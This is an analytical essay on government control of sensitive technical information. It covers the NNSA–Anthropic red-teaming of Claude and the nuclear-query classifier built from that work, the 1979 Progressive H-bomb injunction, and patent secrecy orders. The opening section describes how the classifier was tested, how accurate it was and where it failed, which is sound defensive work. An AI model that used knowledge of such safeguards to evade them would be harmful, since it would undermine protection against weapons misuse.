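An AI developer may want to block dangerous answers, but its staff generally do not know which nuclear information is secret. Officials know, but they could reveal secrets by confirming which of a model's answers are accurate. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tried to overcome this problem with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their work began in April 2024 with red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists tested Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, in a top secret environment.

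After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the method, which the company announced in August 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The NNSA first listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then generated artificial test conversations, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. This method let the NNSA keep its secrets and Anthropic protect its users' conversations.

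In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all the test conversations correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of test prompts at more than 300. If the percentages come from a set of about that size, roughly 220 prompts were nuclear weapons queries and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have a nearly even chance of flagging none of those 80. In ordinary use, where very few people are trying to build a weapon, even that rate could produce more false alarms than real ones.

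The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude traffic. It flagged conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, where nuclear weapons were in the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not report how many real attempts at misuse the classifier caught or missed.

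Anthropic described the project as voluntary cooperation, and it did not depend on the government's power over private information. The company planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. As in the KMS contract, a private company and the government agreed on terms without settling what the Act would have allowed the government to impose.

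Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her doubt about how much danger the classifier prevents is reasonable, but on the government's reading of the Act, a model could still produce Restricted Data from public physics papers alone.

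## What happened in the Progressive case, and what did it settle?

The born-secret rule had its fullest test in court in 1979, when the Energy Department tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge barred publication for just over six months. The government then dropped the case before an appeals court ruled on his order.

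### How Morland wrote the article

*The Progressive* had a circulation of about 40,000 and had campaigned against the nuclear arms race for years. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland to look into government secrecy. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses and had no clearance to see nuclear secrets. He had served in the air force and then worked as a commercial pilot and a carpenter.

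*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes Morland's methods in detail. Its four authors were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which is government-funded but does not design weapons, and they reviewed a draft of the article before supporting the magazine in court. Morland spent six months reading, visiting museums and interviewing people. The Energy Department arranged for him to visit weapons plants as a reporter. He collected diagrams from encyclopedias and kept asking knowledgeable people whether his own diagrams were accurate, which he called "a process of elimination". He wrote that weapons workers enjoyed talking about their jobs and had learned to do it "without using classified words". During a talk at the University of Alabama, he asked a group of about thirty undergraduates whether anyone knew how the bomb worked. One student's answer, though not quite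 correct, implied two of the ideas that the government later called secret.

The finished article explained the general principles of the weapon in words and diagrams. The government said it revealed three secret concepts. It gave no sizes, proportions or exact shapes, and DeVolpi and colleagues thought a country starting from it would still have to spend billions of dollars on development.

Morland's political aim was to show that what many people considered the ultimate secret was not really a secret, and that officials used the appearance of secrecy to keep citizens out of debates about weapons. He told the court that his thesis would hold even if he had the bomb's design wrong, but that the article's value depended on describing it accurately. Compromise was difficult because the passages the government most wanted to remove were also his main evidence.

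### The government's offer and the restraining order

Day sent drafts to several outside reviewers. One of the Argonne physicists, George Stanford, warned him that the article might remove some of the bomb's mystique and encourage research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day answered that mystique did not deter governments with the industry and the desire to build hydrogen bombs, and that its real effect was to keep the public ignorant. Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article and, when the editors refused, gave the draft to the Energy Department.

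In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the trial judge, Warren (1979), described what happened next. On 27 February the department received a copy of the article from Day himself, with a letter asking it to verify the technical accuracy. Two officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 2 March one of them, Duane Sewell, met the editors, told them that the department did not want to stop the whole article, and offered to help them rewrite the secret parts so that they could publish the rest. The government wanted to remove about a fifth of the text. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

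The government sued the next day. The federal judge in Madison disqualified himself, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing. He said from the bench that he would want to think a long time before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. He also thought a delay would do no real harm to a monthly magazine.

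Many newspapers agreed with him at first. The *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price", but by 25 March it had concluded that the government had failed to prove its case.

### The experts' evidence

Both sides relied on affidavits (sworn written statements), so nobody cross-examined the experts. The American Civil Liberties Union asked Warren to appoint an independent panel to advise him. He refused because he thought it would only give him more opinions.

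The government's most eminent witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the wartime fission bomb and chaired a panel that assessed foreign nuclear weapons. Bethe wrote that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons (hydrogen bombs). He did not believe that anyone outside the government's weapons programmes knew the concepts in it. Someone might find Morland's sources in a library, but turning them into his account would take "extensive analysis and creativity". Bethe expected publication to "substantially hasten" other countries' development of hydrogen bombs.

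Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist and government consultant, wrote that no public source correctly described the type of design that the United States used, which was far better than any other known type. The article would save a foreign programme much of the time and money normally needed to find that out. The magazine printed extracts from both sides' statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979). One government witness noted that existing hydrogen-bomb states had taken between two and nine years to progress from a fission explosion to a hydrogen bomb. Another admitted that he was not a scientist and could not assess the article's disclosures himself. He took his technical conclusions from the other affidavits, so his statement added little to the evidence.

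For the defence, Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, wrote that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions after seeing a diagram that Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, had supplied to the *Encyclopedia Americana*. Postol thought they could do it "not within years, but within hours". Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, called Rosengren's statements misleading and partly wrong. Kidder's support mattered because he knew the real designs. Morland argued that a trained scientist working for a foreign government could ask better questions than he had and get the answers faster.

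Some of the defence evidence was weaker than it looked. Seven other physicists backed Postol in nearly identical statements, but the magazine's own notes to the extracts named five signers of such affidavits who were not legally free to read Morland's article. They could vouch for Postol's physics but not check how well it matched the text. Postol had read Morland's draft before he showed how easily one could derive its contents, and a derivation looks much easier to someone who already knows the result. DeVolpi and colleagues, including Postol, admitted that the draft contained a couple of concepts that had not occurred to them, although none of them had tried to design a fusion weapon.

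The government's experts may have made the opposite mistake. One defence witness pointed out that people who work with secret documents may find it hard to judge what outsiders can deduce without them.

Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at MIT, took a position between the two sides. He had worked out one of the three concepts himself in 1973, and he thought the article fell far short of what another country would need to build a bomb, but could still shorten the work. His view is probably the most plausible reading of the evidence. A capable team could have found the ideas without the article, but reading it would have saved them some time.

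### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government claimed that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also argued more broadly that facts from the public domain can become secret when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, if the result threatens immediate and irreparable harm. On this view, a court should compare the new text's practical effect with that of everything already in print.

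Three days before Warren's ruling, James Goodale, a lawyer and an executive of the New York Times Company, objected in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that all invention combines public facts. If the government was right, he argued, any invention in the atomic field would become secret as soon as somebody thought of it. The magazine's lawyers quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had held in an espionage case that condensing and rearranging public information gives a foreign government no "advantage" within the meaning of the law.

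Hand's reasoning works well for facts that a foreign embassy could collect just as easily, such as published production figures. It is less convincing when the published material mixes right and wrong guesses. A reader of all the open literature on hydrogen bombs would still have had to decide which hints to believe, and would have learned something new from a text that identified the correct ones. Goodale's objection still holds, however, because scientists select and combine earlier results in nearly every paper they write. The argument from compilation therefore needs a limit, and the only one the government offered was the seriousness of the harm, judged largely by its own experts.

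The lawsuit also gave foreign readers something they could not get from Morland's article alone, which was confirmation that he had guessed correctly. This began at the first hearing, where the government presented affidavits in which senior officials and the heads of both weapons laboratories swore that the article was accurate. In a later memorandum, which it first filed secretly, the government conceded that its suit confirmed that the article was "in fact essentially correct". DeVolpi and colleagues thought the article had almost no value to another country without such confirmation, and they complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had provided it in public affidavits. His committee sent their letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed the letter anyway.

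### Secret filings

Warren issued a protective order on 14 March, which let the parties file sensitive papers in secret and release edited versions. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances and could read the secret filings. Morland and the editors refused clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish, so their lawyers could not discuss the secret evidence with them.

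This arrangement hurt the defence in at least one way. In a secret affidavit, Rosengren and another government witness charged that Morland must have had a great deal of help from somebody with access to classified designs. Morland learned of the accusation and denied it, but nobody could debate the details in public. DeVolpi and colleagues believed the accusation strongly influenced the court. They later examined the analysis behind it and found no justification for the charge.

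The government also had trouble keeping secrets during the case. It would not let Postol file his statement publicly as written, so he split it in two. Officials then cut the page references from a list in the published version of the second part, but left them in an identical list attached to the first. Any physicist who compared the lists could see which pages the government considered sensitive.

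### Warren's reasoning

Warren gave his opinion on 26 March. He began from the heavy presumption against prior restraint and accepted that only grave national security concerns could overcome it. He based that exception on the remark in *Near v. Minnesota* about troop movements in wartime.

He then concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find "in the public realm". He also gave weight to the skill needed to recognise which public information was relevant and to ask the right questions. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, a result that was not obvious to people without his ability.

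Warren's concern was that the article might help "a medium size nation" develop a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding blind alleys. He no longer described the article as a recipe, as he had at the first hearing, and wrote that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. A country would need large industries and many talented scientists. Warren recalled that in the late 1930s French physicists had left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that nobody noticed for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. He thought delay could matter a great deal, and cited Hitler's failure to get the V-1 and V-2 weapons into use soon enough to change the outcome of the war.

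He weighed this against the public's interest in the article, which he considered small. He could find "no plausible reason" why citizens needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy. This did not really answer Morland, who wanted to publish the details to prove that the secrecy was hollow.

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers in three ways. First, they were a history of events between three and twenty years old, whereas the article contained technical information that a weapons programme could use. Second, the government had shown little more than a risk of embarrassment in 1971. Third, Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear information, which he called the "most vital difference". His second point understated the government's 1971 case, since Justice Stewart had thought the government was right about some of the documents but still voted for the newspapers.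 The other two points are stronger. On the third, Justice White had based his vote partly on the lack of a statute, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions.

Warren analyzed the Act only briefly, quoting its definition of Restricted Data without discussing whether Congress had meant it to cover a private author. He was "convinced" that the words "communicates, transmits or discloses" included publication in a magazine, and he found the law neither vague nor too broad as applied to this article. For the Act to apply, the defendants also had to have reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government argued that its officials' warnings had given them that reason, but Knoll and Day swore that they had none. After studying the documents, Warren sided with the government, but he did not explain why a likely benefit to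 some unnamed country gave the defendants reason to believe that a country "will" use the data.

Warren's opinion centres on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. A mistake in the magazine's favour might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He reasoned that the right to life came first because people must be alive to enjoy any other right. He admitted that he did not know whether the choice was so stark and that only time would tell.

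Warren was weighing expected harms, and he judged that a small chance of an almost unlimited loss outweighed a certain but limited injury to free speech. Many people reason this way about insurance or reactor safety, but as a rule for censorship it has no obvious stopping point, because a large enough disaster can justify a restraint however unlikely it is. The argument also depends on the assumption that only publication can lead to deaths. DeVolpi and colleagues contended that secrecy could too. They considered a ban on nuclear tests the best way to stop the spread of hydrogen bombs, and argued that secrecy kept independent scientists out of debates about it.

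Warren also held that the government had met Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, but he had to alter the test to do so. Stewart required that publication "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, while Warren's conclusions of law relied on "the likelihood" of such damage. He found that the damage would be immediate because the article would speed up other countries' weapons work. That harm might be immediate, but it is much smaller than the nuclear annihilation he used to justify the restraint. Annihilation would come only after a government had decided to build the bomb, spent years on it and then used it.

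Judge Warren did not want to issue the injunction. He announced his view in the morning, then gave the parties until two o'clock to consider mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the news media and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the magazine to compromise and suggested an out-of-court settlement. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a newspaper report of the ruling, says that the parties did not settle and Warren granted a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, it was the first restraint of its kind on an American publication.

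### The reports on the library shelf

The defence soon found better evidence that the secret was out. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports on weapons development, which had been on the open shelves of the scientific library at Los Alamos for several years. The government agreed in writing that one of them revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. It removed both reports from the shelves when it discovered the error.

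The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Warren (1979) refused on 15 June, in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He began with an appeals court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. That court had explained that readers distrust rumours but believe an official who is in a position to know. This reasoning seems to favour the magazine, because official laboratory reports are about as authoritative as a source can be. But Warren relied on other decisions to hold that an earlier release should not bind the government if a further one would endanger national security. He concluded that, "from a legal point of view", the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain.

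He also could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them, which he called "a matter of conjecture". He treated this uncertainty as a reason to keep the injunction, since nobody had shown that it had become useless. But the government had to justify the restraint, and if nobody knew whether other countries already had the information, it is hard to see how publication would surely harm the United States.

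The defence also produced newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the three concepts. Warren found them too speculative to count. He disclosed that in March he had thought two of the concepts might already be public, and that the injunction had therefore depended mainly on the third. He now held that only Morland's article gave an accurate and detailed account of all three together, which made the argument from compilation central to the case.

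### Hansen's letter and the end of the case

The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court both refused to speed up the appeal, so the injunction stayed in place through the summer. By the time the Seventh Circuit heard the case in Chicago in mid-September, the government had changed its argument and now contended that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. The *Chicago Tribune* found this alarming because so many public disputes depend on technical questions.

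Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, made the appeal pointless. As a hobby, he had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified would win. Without having seen Morland's description, Hansen put together his own design and described it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

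The department classified the letter and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, but such an order binds only the people it names and those acting with them. The *Chicago Tribune* told the government it planned to print parts of the letter, but a small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it first, on 16 September. The next day the government withdrew its case against *The Progressive* on the ground that the secret was out.

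Hansen's letter is reasonably good evidence for the defence's claim that others could find what Morland had found. It is imperfect because he wrote it after months of publicity in which officials had confirmed that an amateur could get the answer right.

*The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The government later chose not to prosecute anyone.

### What the case left open

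The Seventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) consists of one word, "dismissed". The judges had heard argument but never said whether Warren was right. It is therefore still unsettled whether the First Amendment allows the government to make a private author's idea secret from the moment it is created, or whether Congress intended the Atomic Energy Act to do so. The appeals court also didn't rule on the compilation argument or the claim that technical information has no constitutional protection.

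Even the meaning of "communicates" is still open to dispute. Goodale argued that Congress had probably copied the language of the Atomic Energy Act from the Espionage Act. In the Pentagon Papers case, the trial judge had held that "communicate" in the Espionage Act did not include "publish", and Justice Douglas agreed. If a higher court took the same view of the Atomic Energy Act, the offence Warren relied on would not apply to magazines or newspapers, and neither would an injunction against committing it.

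Warren's opinion has little formal weight. A federal district court's ruling does not bind other courts, or even the same judge in a later case, although other judges may follow it if they find it persuasive. The injunction was also preliminary, so Warren had to decide only that the government was likely to win at a full trial, and he did so in under three weeks without hearing any expert questioned. Parker (2009) writes in an encyclopedia article, *United States v. Progressive Inc*, that the opinion continues to provide precedent for later decisions on classification, but that is true only in the loose sense that lawyers can cite it as an example.

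Its practical influence may be greater. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the publication of Hansen's letter let the government drop the case without damaging its born-secret reading of the Act. Anthony Lewis, a columnist for the *New York Times*, called the six months of restraint "a dangerous precedent ready for use by other Administrations". The government had obtained its first order within a day of suing, on affidavits the defendants had not had time to answer. An official who wants to stop a publication quickly could reasonably expect another judge to grant at least a few weeks' delay in response to a similar warning.

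## How does a patent secrecy order work?

Officials can impose a patent secrecy order without a judge or a hearing, whereas they needed a judge's approval to stop *The Progressive*. The inventor learns of the order from a letter. The power to issue these orders began as a temporary measure in the First World War and returned in the Second. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a law review article on private inventors (Nestor, 2026), Congress made it permanent as a peace treaty with Japan approached. The treaty would have ended the wartime orders and released the inventions they covered. The resulting Invention Secrecy Act is in sections 181 to 188 of the patent title of the U.S. Code.

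One private application went through nearly every stage of the process. On 28 July 2007 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple in California, applied for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The aircraft would spray a liquid from its tail to coat the missile's nose and blur its sensor. Breaking Silence's *The Patent That Disappeared* (2026), a book chapter about the case, gives the dates.

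### Screening and referral

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application it receives. About 25 of its nearly 9,000 examiners do this alongside their ordinary work and spend little more than two minutes on each application, the examiners' union said in a court filing summarised in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The union puts the number of applications at 600,000 a year, so each screener would spend about 800 hours a year on this work. A USPTO executive testified that screeners flag nearly 20 percent of applications for further review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Two More Unions to Push District Court to Block Trump CBA Order* (2025).

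Both figures come from a lawsuit over whether the office does enough national security work to justify ending its staff's bargaining rights. The union had a reason to play down the screening and the government had a reason to play it up, but both figures could be right, since a two-minute check could easily flag a fifth of all applications if the screeners are cautious. The judge stayed the case in December 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Weather Service Employees Organization v. Trump*.

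Under the Act, the defence agencies can inspect an application for a private invention if the Commissioner for Patents thinks that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. An agency can then require a secrecy order if it concludes that disclosure "would" be detrimental. Federation of American Scientists' *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office*, a copy of the patent office's own account from 1991, emphasises this difference in wording. "Might" is enough for an order only when the government has a property interest in the invention. A private inventor therefore has somewhat better legal protection than a government contractor, but the difference may be small in practice, because the Act requires only the agency's opinion and the agency does not have to give the inventor its reasons.

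Within the Defense Department, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) circulates applications to the armed services and defence agencies and sends back their combined recommendation, as DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* explains. The Energy Department and any other agency that the President designates can also ask for an order. The Atomic Energy Act gives the Energy Department access to nuclear patent applications, but the department must still request a secrecy order to hold back a patent. Once an agency asks for an order, the Commissioner must issue it.

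The Damnjanovics got their order on 22 January 2009, almost eighteen months after they applied. Until then they had been free to discuss the invention in the United States, and investors had shown interest.

### The category list

Screeners compare applications with the Patent Security Category Review List, which the defence agencies write. The current edition is secret, but the Federation of American Scientists obtained the January 1971 edition and a heavily redacted May 2009 edition under the Freedom of Information Act.

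The 1971 list has about twenty broad groups, including computers, materials, navigation equipment, power supply, vehicles and weapons, each divided into narrower entries. Some entries are obviously military, such as chemical warfare agents and self-sealing fuel tanks for aircraft. Nestor found others that would surprise an inventor, including solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats, and unusual hull shapes that reduce drag. One very broad entry covers any weapons system with components that "would bring about a unique result or results".

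Only the broad headings are legible in the 2009 edition, and they match those of 1971. The list's outline therefore survived for nearly four decades, but the entries under the headings could have changed completely. An inventor can learn almost nothing from a heading such as "Computers" about which computing inventions the agencies want to see.

Nestor argues that the government could safely publish more, and points out that Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few redactions. Officials usually answer such requests with the "mosaic" theory that an adversary can combine harmless details into something useful. A detailed list would also show other countries which technologies the American military considers important. Yet inventors currently get very little warning. The standard application form has a box for applications under a secrecy order, but the regulation it cites does not explain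 what might count as a threat.

Besides the list, screeners in 1991 also used the government's lists of export-controlled goods and technologies. In 2012 the patent office asked for public comments on whether it should bar patents that could harm the country's economic security, a consultation listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The Act still refers only to national security.

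### Three types of order

USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, a chapter of the office's manual for examiners, describes three types of order, which differ greatly in how much they restrict.

A Type I order applies to unclassified, export-controlled technology with a military or space use. The inventor may develop and sell the invention within the United States, and may sell it abroad with an export licence, as long as everyone involved knows about the order. According to the 1991 account, compliance "essentially reduces to" obeying the export rules. But the inventor cannot publish the invention or get a patent while the order lasts.

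Under 1986 guidelines, a Defense Department reviewer recommended a Type I order whenever a classified list of critical technologies covered the information. The test was fairly mechanical, since the reviewer did not have to judge what harm the particular invention would do. The department took the procedure from a directive on technical data in its own possession or control. The 1991 account acknowledged that the department was applying it to all applications, including those outside its control.

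A Type II order applies to information that is classified, or that officials could classify, when the owner of the application has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner then handles the invention like any other classified material.

All other secrecy orders are Type III, including every order requested by an agency outside the Defense Department. According to the 1991 account, Type III orders were mainly used for inventions whose content officials would have classified if the government had held a property interest in them. These orders therefore get around the ownership limit in the executive order on classification. They forbid the inventor to disclose the invention to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although many come with a permit that relaxes this rule.

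### Living under an order

An order covers the invention itself as well as the application. The inventor may not publish unpublished details in any form or reveal them to anyone who did not already know of the invention, including her own employees, unless the order permits it. The Act does not forbid her to build the device, but a company would struggle to develop it without telling its engineers what they are making.

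If the inventor has already told American citizens in the United States about her invention, she must inform them of the order and the penalties. If she has told a foreigner, she must not mention the order to that person, and must report the person's name and address and the date of the conversation to the Patent Office.

Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The office can also treat the application as abandoned, and the owner then loses the patent and any claim to compensation.

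Meanwhile, the office continues to examine the application. USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* says that examiners with security clearances do this work in a secure location. If they find the invention patentable, they notify the applicant, and the office holds the application until the order ends. The Damnjanovics received their notice in November 2011, which meant the government had agreed that their invention was new and useful, but the order still barred them from describing it.

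An order lasts one year. The agency can renew it each year, without limit, by stating that the national interest requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without yearly renewal. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration suspended the need for renewal for nearly three decades, so yearly renewal did not begin in practice until 1979.

An inventor who objects can petition the Commissioner to lift the order. She might show, for example, that someone else has already published the same idea, which would make secrecy futile. But the Commissioner forwards the petition to the defence agency that wanted the order, and that agency decides. If it refuses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Act provides no court appeal against the order itself. Few inventors petition at all. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimated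 that the office would receive five petitions a year to lift an order and twenty to modify one or permit a disclosure.

The Act also controls patent applications abroad. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a foreign-filing licence before applying for a patent in another country, unless six months have passed since she filed a US application and no secrecy order has been issued. The US application counts as a request for the licence. An inventor who files abroad without a licence can lose her US patent rights, and can face the same criminal penalties if she did it wilfully. The patent office expects 144 petitions a year for retroactive licences from inventors who made honest mistakes.

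A Type I order lets the owner file in 18 countries that have security agreements with the United States, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The owner must apply in each country separately, because the European Patent Office has no such agreement. Under these agreements, NATO members also impose matching orders on one another's secret applications, and nine of the new American orders in 2024 were of foreign origin.

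### How many orders there are

The Patent Office counts the secrecy orders, and the Federation of American Scientists publishes the totals. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and its earlier notices cover the years before. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | John Doe orders among them | Rescinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
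| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 29 | 81 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 | 28 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 | 77 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 | 30 |

Patent attorney Steve Hansen gave the 2025 totals for orders in force and John Doe orders in his video for inventors, *Your patent sucks* (2026). Breaking Silence gives the same two figures, adds that there were 102 new orders, and cites the Federation's October 2025 data. Agencies must have lifted 30 orders, since 6,471 existing orders plus 102 new ones would otherwise total 6,573, not 6,543.

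New orders are rare compared with applications. The office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, which works out to one new secrecy order for every 4,700 applications and one John Doe order for every 26,000. Hansen said he had never encountered a secrecy order in more than 25 years of practice. The union's figure of about 50 orders a year is close to the total for 2020 but too low for most recent years.

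The stock of orders is large because agencies rarely lift them. From 2020 to 2025 they lifted 111, or about 0.3 percent of the stock each year, and in 2021 they lifted none. The Federation of American Scientists noted in its report on 2017 that agencies renew most orders year after year. Some of these inventions may still be dangerous, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them are, because most military technology becomes outdated quickly. By the time agencies lift an order, the invention may have little left worth protecting. When the Federation asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received patents, the patent office had no record of one.

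Most orders cover inventions in which the government has a property interest, often because it paid for the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' notice on 2006. The jump in 2024 came entirely from this group. The Navy sponsored 168 of that year's orders and the Air Force 113, and none was a John Doe order. Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, about one in nine. The National Security Agency, which was behind the disputed 1978 orders on cipher inventions, sponsored only two of the 674.

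Private inventors have received a much larger share of new secrecy orders in the past. In 1991 they received 506 of 774, so the Act could again affect far more of them without any change in the law.

Many John Doe orders are the milder Type I, which allows private inventors to do ordinary business within the United States. Of the 45 orders in 2020, 21 were John Doe orders and only 11 were not Type I, so at least ten of the John Doe orders must have been Type I.

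### Claims for compensation

The Act entitles inventors to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. Nestor describes two ways to claim it. Once examiners have found the invention patentable, the owner can ask the agency that requested the order to pay, and can sue if it refuses, even while the order is in force. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. The owner can instead wait until the order ends and the patent issues, and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims. An inventor whose idea turns out not to be patentable gets nothing under either route, even though the order also barred her from disclosing it.

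Otto Halpern, a physicist who had invented a way of evading radar, won the right to sue for compensation while his invention was still under a secrecy order. The government argued that the courts could not hear his claim until it lifted the order. In 1958 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a judge could try the case behind closed doors if this posed no "serious risk of divulgence of military secrets". The decision did not settle how much an inventor should receive.

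The main obstacle for later claimants was proving the amount of their loss. James Constant, a Californian, was under an order from 1969 to 1971 for a radar system that could track shipping containers or parts on an assembly line. A court denied him damages in 1982, and courts have repeatedly rejected such claims because the inventor could not prove an actual loss. The inventor in *Hornback v. United States* had been under an order for thirteen years. According to Breaking Silence, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, rejected his claim on statutory grounds.

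The Damnjanovics' case shows this difficulty. An inventor would normally prove a loss with offers from investors, licensing talks or foreign sales, but the order forbade the conversations that would have created this evidence. They asked the Air Force for compensation in the summer of 2012, and it refused. It renewed the order in November 2013, and they sued in May 2014. The order was over by 6 January 2015, when their patent issued. In September, a judge dismissed part of the case and let part of it continue.

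The Air Force then settled for $63,000, or about $10,500 for each year of secrecy. The Federation dates the agreement to 1 December 2015. Breaking Silence says the case was settled in March 2017 on confidential terms, but the Federation's account is more reliable because it identifies the court document and the sum.

These cases support the conclusion of the House committee that studied the subject in 1980, quoted by Nestor, that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real." A few inventors may have settled with an agency without going to court, so the lawsuits could make the system look somewhat less generous than it is. But a company deciding whether to risk an order could not sensibly count on being paid.

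### Why no court has ruled on free speech

The Federation of American Scientists (2013) noted that John Doe orders might be vulnerable under the First Amendment as prior restraints, but that nobody seemed to have challenged one in court on that ground. The Damnjanovics did so in 2014, arguing that the order on their invention unconstitutionally stopped them from discussing it, even with potential customers.

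The judge dismissed the claim without ruling on the argument. The couple had asked the court to declare the order unconstitutional and had not sought money for the violation of their right to speak. A federal court can make such a declaration only if the plaintiff faces a present or imminent harm. By the time the judge considered the claim, the order had ended, and the Air Force said the restriction was now a past injury.

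The government can therefore avoid a constitutional ruling by lifting an order after the inventor sues. It may have honest reasons, since a lawsuit forces officials to review an old file. In this case, though, the Air Force had renewed the order six months before the suit and lifted it less than eight months after it.

An inventor whose order is still in force could bring the claim, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence or even end a case if the subject itself is too sensitive. She would also have to argue her case without revealing the invention, or risk prison. Nestor searched two legal databases and found only one other relevant case that raised the First Amendment, brought by a man who represented himself and could not show that he was under an order. Similar claims may exist under seal.

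Nestor believes the Act as a whole may be constitutional but some orders on private inventors may not be. Part of her argument rests on *Farag v. DTRA*, a 2007 case in which an inventor sued to make the government impose a secrecy order on his own patent application. The application described a cheap and fast way of separating the uranium used in bombs, and the Defense and Energy Departments had refused his request for an order. He later demanded $500 million. The judge held that the danger of somebody reading the application and causing a nuclear disaster was "too remote and generalized" for the inventor to sue.

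Nestor probably goes too far in thinking this statement casts doubt on every secrecy order. The judge was deciding whether Farag himself had suffered an injury, not whether a defence agency could reasonably fear a disclosure. The case is better evidence that officials do not impose an order on every invention with a frightening description. They may have doubted that his process worked.

### Inventions that never reach the Patent Office

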